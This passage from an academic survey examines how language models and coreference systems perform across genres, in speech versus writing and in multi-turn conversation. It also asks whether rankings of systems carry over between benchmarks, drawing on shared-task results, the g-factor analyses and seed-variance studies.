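When a different team annotates each genre in a collection, genre and annotation change together, and no calculation can separate their effects. Having one team apply the same rules to every genre avoids most of this problem. The team still has to check that its annotators interpret the rules the same way for a vlog as for a biography, by having two people independently annotate some documents in each genre and reporting their agreement for each one.

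## Large language models on speech, writing and multi-turn dialogue

Most of the parsers and coreference systems in the last two sections learned their task from one annotated corpus and scored lower on text unlike it. Large language models learn from much broader text, including novels, news, forum posts, manuals and transcripts. One view is that this breadth has largely solved the problem. If a model's training data includes plenty of every genre, almost nothing is out of domain, so transfer loss should be close to zero and only differences in difficulty should remain. Adding BERT to a parser halved its errors on fiction, which is early evidence for this view.

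The opposing view is that the gap persists in new forms. Written text is easier to collect than transcripts of talk, and even a large collection of transcripts leaves out what the speakers could see. In a conversation, a model also receives its task piece by piece and has to work with its own earlier replies, and a corpus of finished texts tests neither. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so they have to look for evidence by testing one model on both speech and writing, or by giving it the same task in different ways.

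### Linking "the door" to the house

In December 2025, Levine and Zeldes tested three language models on bridging, the kind of link that connects "the door" to a house mentioned earlier. The test set has 32 documents and 562 bridging expressions. In the first of three subtasks, the model must find the expressions that depend on something mentioned earlier. In the second, it is given each correct expression and must identify what it depends on. In the third, it is given both ends of the link and must name the type, such as part and whole (a house and its door) or comparison ("several women" and "other women").

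| | Finding the expression (F1) | Choosing the antecedent (% correct) | Naming the type (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40 | 49 | 69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 | 28 | 61 |
| Qwen3 235B | 17 | 17 | 53 |
| Human annotators, all pairs | 62 | 84 | 79 |
| Human annotators, most expert pair | 79 | 90 | 82 |

The human figures measure how often two annotators agreed on a different set of 32 documents. They exaggerate the gap on the second subtask, because the annotators' choices of antecedent were compared only for the 336 expressions that both had found, which were probably the clearer ones, while GPT-5 had to choose an antecedent for all 562. On the first subtask, GPT-5 did better than the weakest pair of trained students, who agreed at an F1 of 24, and worse than the other three pairs.

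GPT-5 did worse at bridging on the spoken genres than on the written ones on every measure. Zhu and colleagues found the reverse for a neural coreference system on an earlier version of the same corpus. One likely reason for the difference is that "I" and "you" are easy to resolve and raise coreference scores on speech, and bridging has no similar easy cases. Without such cases, speech is harder than writing, as it was for Walker's two methods.

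Levine and Zeldes did not test why speech was harder. One possible reason is that the excerpts were short. For the first subtask, GPT-5 saw one sentence at a time with 50 tokens on either side, so it often couldn't tell whether "the door" was new or had been mentioned several minutes earlier. But short excerpts can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 also did worse on speech when it was given both ends of the link and only had to name the type. The setting may also matter. A speaker who says "the door" may mean the door of the room, which the annotation rules do not count as bridging, and a transcript doesn't show the room.

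The labels may also be less consistent for speech. Levine and Zeldes report human agreement for each pair of annotators but not for each genre, although they could calculate it by genre from their two independent annotations of 32 documents. If people agree less about speech, GPT-5 would score lower there even if it understood speech and writing equally well. The sample is also small, with about 12 spoken and 20 written documents, since six of the sixteen genres are spoken. The comparison also relies on a single run of a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times.

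### Instructions about blocks

A test on the Minecraft building conversations is closer to the pump dialogues. In June 2025, Madge and colleagues gave the conversation so far and a screenshot to Qwen2-VL, a 2024 model that handles images and text, and asked it to draw a box around whatever an expression such as "the pillar" referred to. They measured how much its box overlapped the correct one, as a share of the area the two boxes cover together. The overlap reached 50% for only 29% of 423 expressions, far below the model's results on the usual test sets of photographs. The average overlap was 30%, compared with 11% for a box around the whole picture.

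The model did worse on longer conversations (a correlation of −0.25 with the number of utterances) and on scenes with more blocks that were not part of the answer (−0.34). Both results fit Walker's observation that an expert can return to an object after discussing several other parts. But this test changes the pictures as well as the language, and a model trained mostly on photographs may have trouble with a world made of cubes. Madge and colleagues did not test the model on the same screenshots with a plain description instead of the dialogue.

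### The coreference competitions of 2025 and 2026

An annual competition in coreference resolution, run on the CorefUD corpora, provides a larger comparison. The competing systems are of two main kinds. Encoder-based systems, like the neural system that Zhu and colleagues tested, pick the most probable antecedent for each expression. Language models instead write the text out again with tags that show which expressions refer to the same thing. In the 2025 competition (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*), the best encoder-based system had a CoNLL F1 of 75.8 and the best language model had 63.0. In 2026, on 27 corpora instead of 22, the scores were 77.1 and 74.3, so the gap fell from almost 13 points to less than 3.

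CorPipe, from Charles University in Prague, won in both years. Its 2026 version averaged the predictions of seven copies of a model with about six billion parameters. The best language-model entry in both years was a version of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters in 2025 and 27 billion in 2026. Both teams had fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the competition's corpora. The 2026 entry is the system by Bourgois and colleagues. The last column of the table gives the scores of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which had no further training and worked from detailed instructions and a few examples from each corpus.

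| Corpus | Kind of text | CorPipe, 2026 | Gemma 3 12B, 2025 | Gemma 3 27B, 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English LitBank | Fiction | 85.3 | 69.0 | 85.4 | 63.0 |
| French LitBankFr | Novels | 82.5 | – | 80.2 | 46.7 |
| Dutch OpenBoek | Novels | 74.7 | – | 77.4 | 39.3 |
| French ANCOR | Conversation | 76.5 | 66.7 | 77.3 | 46.4 |
| Czech PDTSC | Recorded dialogue | 76.7 | – | 70.9 | 40.9 |
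| Czech PDT | Newspapers and magazines | 81.8 | 71.3 | 76.3 | 40.3 |
| Czech PCEDT | Translated *Wall Street Journal* | 79.3 | 65.1 | 72.8 | 36.7 |
| Spanish AnCora | News | 85.3 | 74.4 | 78.3 | 47.3 |

The fine-tuned language model has caught up with CorPipe on fiction and on French conversation, but it trails by five to seven points on the news corpora and on Czech dialogue. Between 2025 and 2026, the best language model's score rose by 16 points on English fiction and 11 on French conversation, but by only four to eight on news. This may be partly because the 2025 system read eight to ten sentences at a time with at most 700 characters of earlier text, while the 2026 system could read about 3,000 tokens. The longer context could help with novels, where "she" may refer to a character last mentioned pages earlier.

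The three Czech corpora allow the best comparison of speech with news because they share a language and belong to one collection. CorPipe scored 3.9 points lower on the dialogues than on the average of the two news corpora, and Gemma 3 27B scored 3.7 points lower. Both had trained on all three corpora, so by the last section's reasoning the dialogues are harder, and the language model's broader training data did not reduce the gap. The true gap may be larger, because the 50-sentence limit on annotation in the dialogues removes the longest links.

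In these results, a system's weakness on long texts can be mistaken for a weakness on a genre. Another 2026 entry, from the University of West Bohemia, used mainly the same Gemma model and finished only half a point behind Bourgois and colleagues' system overall. On the French novels, however, it scored 60.5 against their 80.2. Its developers had it read the longest texts through a moving window to save computation. When Novák and colleagues sorted all the documents by how far apart the mentions of one entity were, this system lost about 15 points on the documents with the longest distances, while the score of Bourgois and colleagues' system stayed about the same. Someone who had tested only the West Bohemia system might have concluded that language models are bad at French novels.

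The prompted model is the better test of whether broad training is enough, because it was not fine-tuned on the corpora. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 46.2, below the 54.5 of the organisers' simple reference system. Much of this deficit comes from the annotation rules. Spanish and Czech speakers often leave out a subject pronoun, and the annotators inserted a marker wherever one was missing. The team that entered Haiku had not set it up to insert these markers, and it recovered only 3% of the missing pronouns in Spanish news, 10% and 12% in the two Czech news corpora, and 42% in Czech dialogue. That probably explains why Haiku did slightly better on Czech speech than on Czech news, while the fine-tuned systems did worse on speech. The markers don't explain the whole deficit, because Haiku also trailed by more than 20 points on English fiction, which has none.

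In 2025 a stronger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better in the same role, averaging 61.7 from examples alone against 56.0 for that year's reference system. It scored 71.9 on French conversation, 54.3 on Czech newspapers and 80.2 on Ancient Hebrew, where it beat CorPipe by ten points. Novák and colleagues could not explain the Hebrew result. The corpus comes from the Hebrew Bible, and a likely reason is that the model was trained on some of the many online translations and commentaries that spell out who "he" is in each verse. If so, its broad training did cover this kind of text, but the high score is weak evidence of how well it would handle Hebrew texts that have no commentaries.

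The competition's main score favors the language models because it accepts an expression if the system has found its main word. Bourgois and colleagues' system marks only main words, so its score falls from 74.3 to 41.8 when the whole phrase must match, while CorPipe's falls from 77.1 to 74.1. The fine-tuned systems were also tested on text from the same corpora they were trained on. A three-point gap between two such in-domain scores is weak evidence of which system would do better on a genre that neither had seen.

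### The same task, whole or in pieces

Walker's comparison of writing with dialogue changed the words, pronouns and subject matter along with the kind of language. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) kept the task fixed in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 instructions from existing tests, split each one into pieces, and gave the same content to a model in three ways: as the original instruction, as a list of all the pieces in one message, or as a conversation in which each message added at most one piece.

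One of their problems asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the conversation, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add that he is preparing to fight his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60 and, last, that some melt. A model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will say three hours, and must change its answer to five when it learns about the melting.

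A cheap language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It had all the pieces and chose which to reveal next, rewording each one to suit the conversation. The conversation ended when the model under test gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six tasks, ten times for each instruction, in more than 200,000 conversations. The table gives the scores of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025.

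| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Maths word problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Averaged over all models and tasks, scores were 39% lower when the instruction was given in pieces over a conversation than when the original was given whole. Every model scored lower on every task, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best in early 2025. Listing the pieces in one message kept 95% of the original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Scores fell even when the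 instruction was split into only two pieces, though Laban and colleagues tested this with just two models and 31 instructions.

They split the loss into ability and reliability. For each instruction, they calculated two figures from the ten scores:

aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

When models received the task through a conversation instead of the original instruction, their aptitude fell by 16% on average and their unreliability rose by 112%. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly keep their ability but become erratic.

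That conclusion depends partly on the definitions. On four of the six tasks, an answer is either right or wrong and scores 100 or 0. Suppose a model solves a problem ten times out of ten when it gets the whole instruction and three times out of ten in conversation. Its 90th percentile is 100 in both cases, so its aptitude is unchanged, but its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. Separating the two measures does show that most failures are recoverable, since another attempt at the same conversation often succeeds. But "a minor loss in aptitude" can still leave the user with a model that fails seven times out of ten.

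Laban and colleagues found in the conversations that the models often proposed a full solution too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on that solution after later messages had contradicted it. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. BFP had a cruder version of this fault in 1989, because it looked for its centre in the previous utterance. Minimising randomness in the models' word choices barely helped in conversation. Repeating all the earlier pieces in every message raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59 to 65, compared with 93 for the original instructions. One final message that restated everything raised it to 77, but in real use nobody knows in advance which message will be the last.

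The simulated user is artificial. Real people seldom give out facts one at a time, and a person who could state the whole task would often just do so. Laban and colleagues accept that their conversations are not representative of real ones, but they think the true loss is probably larger, because their simulated user never wanders off the subject and always supplies everything the model needs by the end. One source of difficulty in the pump dialogues is also missing, because nothing in these conversations depends on an object that the user can see and the model can't.

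### Newer models in 2026

Every 2026 study of this kind still finds a loss in performance, but none shows clearly whether the loss has shrunk, because the studies use different tasks. The closest to a rerun is *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), which tested five models on whole instructions and on instructions revealed in pieces. All five did worse when the instructions came in pieces. The loss was moderate and fairly similar across models for writing text from data, but varied much more between models for code and maths.

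In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) applied the design to 750 questions that need several facts to answer, and ran 1.5 million conversations with ten models. The pieces of each question depend on one another, so later messages use phrases like "that person" or "that film", which the model has to resolve. Without any outside documents, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 23 to 19, a loss of 17%. When a search program fetched passages at each turn, using everything the user had said so far, the loss was 11.7%. The gap between good and bad runs grew by 47%, compared with 112% in Laban and colleagues' experiment.

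These losses are much smaller than 39%, but not mainly because the models are newer. Llama 3.3 70B was in both experiments, and it lost 36% in the first but only about six points in the second, where the average score for whole questions was 44. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer model and the best of the ten, lost 5.4 points, about as much as Llama. The exception is Google's Gemma 4 31B, which lost only 0.7 points, although its runs became nearly twice as variable.

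Much of the loss that Handa and Azad measured came from rewording the prompt into pieces, not from conversation. Without the search program, the model lost 2.5 points when all the pieces came in one message and another 1.5 when they came one by one. With the search program, the rewording lowered the score by 5.8 points, averaged over the seven search methods, and the conversation raised it by 0.6. The program searches again after every message, so it has more chances to find a passage that it missed. But in conversation the model had more trouble using what the program found. Even when the program had fetched every passage needed under both conditions, the model scored 11.6 points lower in conversation.

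Conversations in which the user's wishes change are a harder test. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 with simulated users who add details, revise them or switch to a different request. Scores were up to about 30% lower than when the same problem was given in a single message, and DeepSeek V3.2 lost about that much on database queries. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4.1 lost half its score on database queries even though the user's wishes didn't change. This hints that the drop has shrunk on this kind of task, but the two experiments used different questions. On a test of repairing real software, several systems, including GPT-5.1, used up their allowance of 100 actions before finishing.

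Programming conversations show a related failure. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 tasks, each with eight rounds of requests, and found that 40% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model, lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier. Later rounds rarely restored it. The losses clustered around requests to handle errors or accept more kinds of input. This measure differs from the 39% because it counts behaviour lost as requirements accumulate, which can also happen in code written by people.

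### Test prompts and real conversations

How much these losses matter depends on how people write to language models. Herlihy and colleagues (2024), cited by Laban and colleagues, analyzed public chat logs and found that people often leave out information the model needs, with mild and severe omissions about equally common. Most tests, however, consist of single, complete instructions. According to Laban and colleagues, even most earlier tests with several turns are chains of small tasks that can be scored separately, so the model rarely has to combine information from different messages.

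A comparison of this kind can show that a test leaves out a common form of request, but not how well a model handles that form, because logs don't include correct answers. Logs also don't include the same request written out in full, so a poor reply to a vague message could come from the vagueness or from the difficulty of the question. People who gave up on a model leave no further records, which makes it difficult to check Laban and colleagues' suggestion that these failures are one reason some people make little use of AI. Public logs come from people who agreed to share them or who used a free research site, and these people may not resemble a particular company's customers.

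Logs and experiments are more useful together, because a loss measured in an experiment can be weighted by how often it occurs in the logs. Suppose a model scores 90 on complete requests and 65 on requests that arrive in pieces, and 40% of the customers in a company's logs write in pieces. The company should expect an average score of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 65 = 80 if both groups ask for equally difficult things. That assumption is doubtful, because customers may write in pieces when their tasks are hard to state.

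## Do rankings of systems carry over from one test to another?

Language models all lost points when they received their tasks in pieces over a conversation, but the better of two models may still be better after the loss. There is stronger evidence that rankings carry over from one test to another than that scores do. Most of the evidence on rankings comes from studies that run hundreds of systems on the same pair of tests.

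### Hundreds of systems on two tests

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 image classifiers of many designs. They tested each one on images like those it was trained on and on images from a different source, then plotted it as a point, with the first score on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical. If scores carried over exactly, the points would lie on the diagonal. If only the ranking carried over, they would lie along some other rising line.

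Scores near 100% bunch together, so the researchers stretched both axes with the probit function, written Φ⁻¹. It turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. They then fitted a straight line and calculated R², the share of the variation in the second score that the line accounts for.

| Trained on | Second test | Models | R² |
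|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | New photos, collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photos from a different source | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet (larger photos) | New photos, collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
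| Wildlife cameras, models with no pretraining | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

In the first four rows, the line leaves less than 2% of the variation unexplained. The models still lost accuracy on the new images, because a correlation shows only that the points lie along a line, and the line can be well below the diagonal. Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how this can happen. Suppose a classifier has to separate two clouds of points, and the new test multiplies the distance between their centres by α and the width of each cloud by γ. Then, for any linear classifier,

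Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

One of their simulations uses a slope α/γ of 0.7. With that slope, four classifiers would score as follows.

| Old accuracy | Φ⁻¹ | × 0.7 | New accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.18 | 57.0% | 3.0 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.59 | 72.2% | 7.8 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.90 | 81.5% | 8.5 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.15 | 87.5% | 7.5 |

All four classifiers lose accuracy, but their ranking stays the same. This result depends on the assumption that the direction of the change is unrelated to how the classifiers learned. A classifier that has already seen data like the new test can do better on it than its accuracy on the original test would predict. That matters for genres, because one system's training data may include a lot of conversation and another's almost none.

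The linear relationship also did not hold in some of the experiments. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue photographs from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on photographs from another hospital. When the researchers added random speckle to the CIFAR-10 photos, R² fell to 0.44, but it was 0.93 when the speckle had the same statistical pattern as the photos. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that the correlation can turn negative when the training labels are noisy and the inputs contain many irrelevant features, so that systems that score better on the original test score worse on the new one. This could happen with corpora like Phrase Detectives, whose training labels come partly from game players or software.

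### The same plot for question answering

Photographs are very different from text, but *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) includes the same kind of plot for more than 350 question-answering models. The home test was SQuAD, and the other 15 test sets included questions about news, Reddit posts, product reviews, film plots, medical articles and school science.

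Nearly all the models scored lower on other test sets than on SQuAD, and the models that scored best on SQuAD dropped the most. Among models adapted to the task in the same way, however, the SQuAD score predicted the average score on the other 15 sets well. The network's design did not affect this relationship, its size had little effect, and two training methods meant to make models more robust did not help.

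The models fell on several lines, though, depending on how they had been adapted. Models fully fine-tuned on SQuAD's training questions lay on the lowest line. Models that answered from instructions alone, or from one or four worked examples in the prompt, lay well above it. The best fine-tuned model beat the best prompted one by more than ten points on SQuAD, yet the two did about equally well on the other sets. A SQuAD leaderboard is therefore a fair guide to choosing between fine-tuned models, but a poor one when the choice includes a prompted model.

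An average over 15 test sets also hides some differences between them. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with web search results, the lines were flatter, so a gain on SQuAD brought only a small gain. On DROP, whose questions often need counting or arithmetic, fine-tuned models improved quickly only once they had passed about 70 on SQuAD. Where a line is flat, two systems can score almost the same on the new test, and which one scores higher is then mostly luck.

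### One factor behind many benchmarks

With more than two tests, researchers can ask whether a single ranking underlies all of them. The question comes from psychology. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which he attributed to a single general ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) treats language models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. In a table of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, eight benchmarks had enough scores to compare. All 28 pairs of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82.

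The usual next step is to find the first principal component, which is the weighted average of the benchmarks that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If every pair of *k* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, its share of the variance is

share = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

Krakauer found that the first principal component explained 90% of the variance among the 19 models with scores on all five core tests, which covered general knowledge, maths, science and programming. Five unrelated benchmarks would give 20%, and five that all correlate with one another at 0.875 would give 90%. The figure in human testing is typically 40–60%.

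Studies of more models have found lower figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac, whom Krakauer cites, found 66% with 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Part of the difference from the smaller studies comes from the method, since these two larger studies used factor analysis. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that principal component analysis treats all the variance as shared between benchmarks, while factor analysis sets some aside as measurement error or as specific to one benchmark.

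The remaining 10% to 34% of the variance is enough to reorder models that are close together. Suppose models' scores on a new test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the general factor accounts for 75% of the variance. The other 25% then has a standard deviation of 5 points for each model, or about 7 for the difference between two models. The table gives the chance that, of two models, the one weaker on the general factor scores higher on the new test.

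| Gap in general ability | 90% shared | 75% shared | 66% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 25% | 34% | 36% |
| 10 points | 1% | 8% | 11% |
| 20 points | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The general factor is therefore useful for telling apart models of very different ability, but it only weakly predicts which of two leading models will do better at a particular job. These chances also depend on the new test resembling the ones in the set. Krakauer's five benchmarks consist of exam questions and programming problems, and none involves a conversation.

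Even the 90% partly reflects improvement over time. Companies build each new model to improve on the last, so later models tend to do better on every test. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies for the same reason, since both increase with age. Models also learn from much the same text, and their makers tune them to well-known benchmarks.

Krakauer divided the models by release date and compared their scores on four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, 80% among seven from mid-2024, and 64% among four released later. He suggests that models trained to reason at length have begun to specialise, but says that four models are too few to confirm it. By a rough calculation, the first component would account for about 60% of the variance among four models on four benchmarks even if the scores were unrelated,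 so a sample this small can show little.

### Pronoun puzzles and pronouns in real texts

Many researchers expected one test of pronoun resolution, the Winograd schema, to predict performance everywhere else. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences in which changing a word or phrase changes who the pronoun refers to. In "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset", "he" is Jim, and if "yelled at" becomes "comforted", "he" is Kevin. Grammar and gender don't help, so a solver seems to need common sense. Language models eventually did so well on these schemas that some of the test's inventors declared it solved.

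Porada and Cheung (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, examined the reasoning behind this use of puzzles. If the puzzles are harder than ordinary pronouns, a system that is better at the puzzles should also be better at ordinary pronouns. For any two systems A and B, a set of puzzles C and a set of ordinary cases D, the assumption is that

score(A, C) > score(B, C) implies score(A, D) > score(B, D)

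The test covered 11 datasets, six of pronouns from real texts and five of puzzles. To make the datasets comparable, every system got the same kind of question, a short passage with one pronoun and two possible antecedents. The main systems compared were Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 language model that was given 32 worked examples, and Maverick, a smaller system trained on OntoNotes to resolve coreference.

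| Accuracy | OntoGUM (12 or more genres) | PreCo (exam texts) | Original Winograd puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick | 90% | 94% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84% | 88% | 82% |
| The two combined | 90% | 95% | 84% |

Llama beat Maverick on four of the five puzzle sets but lost to it on pronouns from real texts. Maverick also won the fifth puzzle set, which consists of altered posts from internet forums and so may be closer to real text than to puzzles. Rankings did carry over when Porada and Cheung compared language models with the rule-based Stanford system. With the better prompts, the language models beat it on the puzzles and on nearly all the real texts.

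One possible explanation is that Llama neglected gender and number, which the puzzles never require but real texts often do. In one PreCo passage, a wife hides a lover in the closet of "her" bedroom, and gender helps show whose bedroom it is. Porada and Cheung tested this explanation by adding the correct gender to the prompt, but Llama's accuracy on ARRAU rose only from 86% to 87%. Adding the correct grammatical number, or whether the antecedent was a person, place or organisation, didn't help either. Adding the answer itself raised accuracy to 99%, so Llama could use hints that settled the question.

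They prefer another explanation but have not tested it. A solver can answer a Winograd puzzle by replacing the pronoun with each name and choosing the more likely sentence, which is close to what language models learn to do in training. In many real passages, the more likely sentence isn't the right reading. Up to 30% of the original puzzles may have been in the training text of models like Llama, but leaked test items can't account for the whole pattern, because the result was the same on datasets that almost certainly weren't in that text.

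The combined system in the table is evidence that Maverick and Llama have different strengths. It used Maverick's answer when Maverick had found more than two mentions of a person or thing, and Llama's answer otherwise. Maverick was better at tracking the main characters, and Llama at tracking people and things that appear once or twice. Their ranking on a new genre may therefore depend on how often its texts mention the same few things, as dialogues about a pump repeatedly mention the pump.

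Two systems can also swap ranks because of what the annotators marked. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* compares LingMess with Link-Append, a system built on a language model with 13 billion parameters, after both trained on OntoNotes. Link-Append had the higher CoNLL F1 on OntoNotes and on five of six other corpora, but LingMess led on the sixth, LitBank's fiction, by 65.5 to 64.3. This is probably because LingMess marks fewer expressions, which lowers its score on most corpora but lowers it less on LitBank, where the annotators marked only six types of entity. The lead is 1.2 points on ten test documents, so it could also be chance.

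### The choice of systems decides the correlation

An experiment in the same thesis shows how much a correlation depends on which systems it includes. Newer coreference systems usually contain newer language models, so a better score might come from the language model rather than the design. The experimenters therefore rebuilt four designs around the same model, DeBERTa-large, and gave each the same range of training settings. They also built a fifth, Link-Append, around a language model of similar size to DeBERTa-large instead of the 13-billion-parameter one. They trained all five on OntoNotes. GAP is a set of pronouns from Wikipedia, and the other scores are CoNLL F1.

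| Design | OntoNotes, as published | OntoNotes, similar size | OntoGUM | GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2F (2018) | 76.9 | 81.2 | 66.9 | 78.1 |
| S2E (2021) | 80.3 | 80.5 | 65.9 | 79.9 |
| WLC (2021) | 81.0 | 81.1 | 65.8 | 78.8 |
| LingMess (2023) | 81.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 79.4 |
| Link-Append (2023) | 83.3 | 66.2 | 45.8 | 63.3 |

C2F, the oldest design, was 4.5 points behind LingMess on OntoNotes in the published results, but only 0.5 behind when both used the same language model. The published scores come from the OntoNotes test set and the same-model scores from its development set, so the first two columns are only roughly comparable. C2F was also the best of the five on OntoGUM's genres, while S2E came fourth on OntoNotes and first on GAP. C2F's win on new genres also depends on the language model. With a smaller version of DeBERTa, the four designs ranked in the same order on OntoNotes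 and OntoGUM, and C2F was last on both.

Across all five designs, the correlation between OntoNotes and OntoGUM scores is 0.998, and between OntoNotes and GAP it is 0.99. Without Link-Append, which scores far below the others at this size, the correlations are 0.49 and −0.34. The first pair of figures suggests that OntoNotes predicts performance on new genres almost perfectly, but it is almost no help in choosing among the four leading designs.

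This follows from what a correlation measures. If two tests are equally variable, the expected correlation between them is the ranking coefficient from generalizability theory for a single genre:

*r* = σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₛg)

Suppose that systems' suitability for a particular test has a standard deviation (σₛg) of 3 points. If their overall quality has a standard deviation (σₛ) of 15 points, the correlation between tests is 225/234, or 0.96. If it is 3 points the correlation is 0.5, and if it is 1 point the correlation is 0.1. Scores on one test predict scores on another equally well in all three cases, because the typical error comes from the same 3 points. Many of the models in Miller and colleagues' image experiments were simple methods or had learned from a fraction of the data, so the plots covered a wide range of scores. The fits are too tight for range alone to explain them, but a high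 R² across a thousand models doesn't show that the best five are in the right order.

Repeated training runs of one model are the extreme case, because they produce systems of almost the same quality. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 runs for each of two sizes of BERT, trained to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. For the smaller BERT, scores on the validation and test halves of the same dataset were nearly uncorrelated. The top 15% of runs on the validation half beat the average by only 0.09 points on the test half. The larger BERT's scores varied almost three times as much between runs, and its validation and test scores were more strongly correlated. Both halves contain the same kind of text, so a ranking of nearly equal systems can fail to carry over even within one genre.

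### A hundred copies of one model

Copies of a system that score almost the same on one test can also differ greatly on another. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained BERT and had the same training data, differing only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. On new examples like those in training, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

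The researchers then tested them on HANS, a set of sentences built to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. That fails on "the doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On examples like this, where the subject and object are swapped, the copies scored between 0% and 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Nearly all the variation between copies was in one of the six main categories in HANS, the one that contains these swaps.

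The training examples rarely show that this shortcut is wrong, so a copy that uses it and a copy that has learned something about subjects and objects get the same score on tests that resemble the training data. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that found the two groups of copies had settled on different kinds of solution. Training adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors, and it had led the two groups to separate regions of possible weights where errors are low.

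HANS tests specific constructions, while a new genre mixes many, so copies of a model probably differ less on real texts. When Awadalla and colleagues trained six copies of one question-answering model, the copies hardly differed in average performance on the 15 other test sets. But a genre that relies heavily on one construction could expose differences between copies. Comparing two designs from one training run of each can't show whether the winner has a better design or had a luckier run. Researchers can address this by training several copies of each design and reporting the spread on both the old and new genres.

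### Predicting success from what a task demands

If overall scores can't rank closely matched systems on an unfamiliar task, more detailed information about the task and the systems might. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that a model's average score on a maths benchmark is a poor predictor of whether it will solve a particular problem or how it will score on other maths benchmarks. Factor analysis doesn't solve this, because the factors it finds change with the models and benchmarks in the sample.

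They wrote 18 rubrics that rate how much of some ability or kind of knowledge a question demands, from 0 for none to 5 or more. For example, a question about what Sally believes after Anne has moved her marble might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic. Two of the scales cover things that make a question harder without requiring more ability, such as length. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions and estimated each model's level on every scale.

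The prediction comes from comparing the two profiles. Suppose a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because it is only at 2 on the second scale and the question requires 4. An overall score could not show this, since the system's levels add up to 9 and the question's to 5. In practice, the researchers trained a small program for each model to predict success from the demand levels. These programs predicted better than ones that worked directly from the text of the question, especially on unseen tasks and benchmarks.

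*Beyond Scores* (2026) tests a later method of this kind on 41 models. The method estimates each model's abilities from one benchmark and predicts which questions the model will get right on another. The measure was AUC, the chance that a question the model got right has a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. The average AUC was between 0.77 and 0.86 over six pairings of benchmarks.

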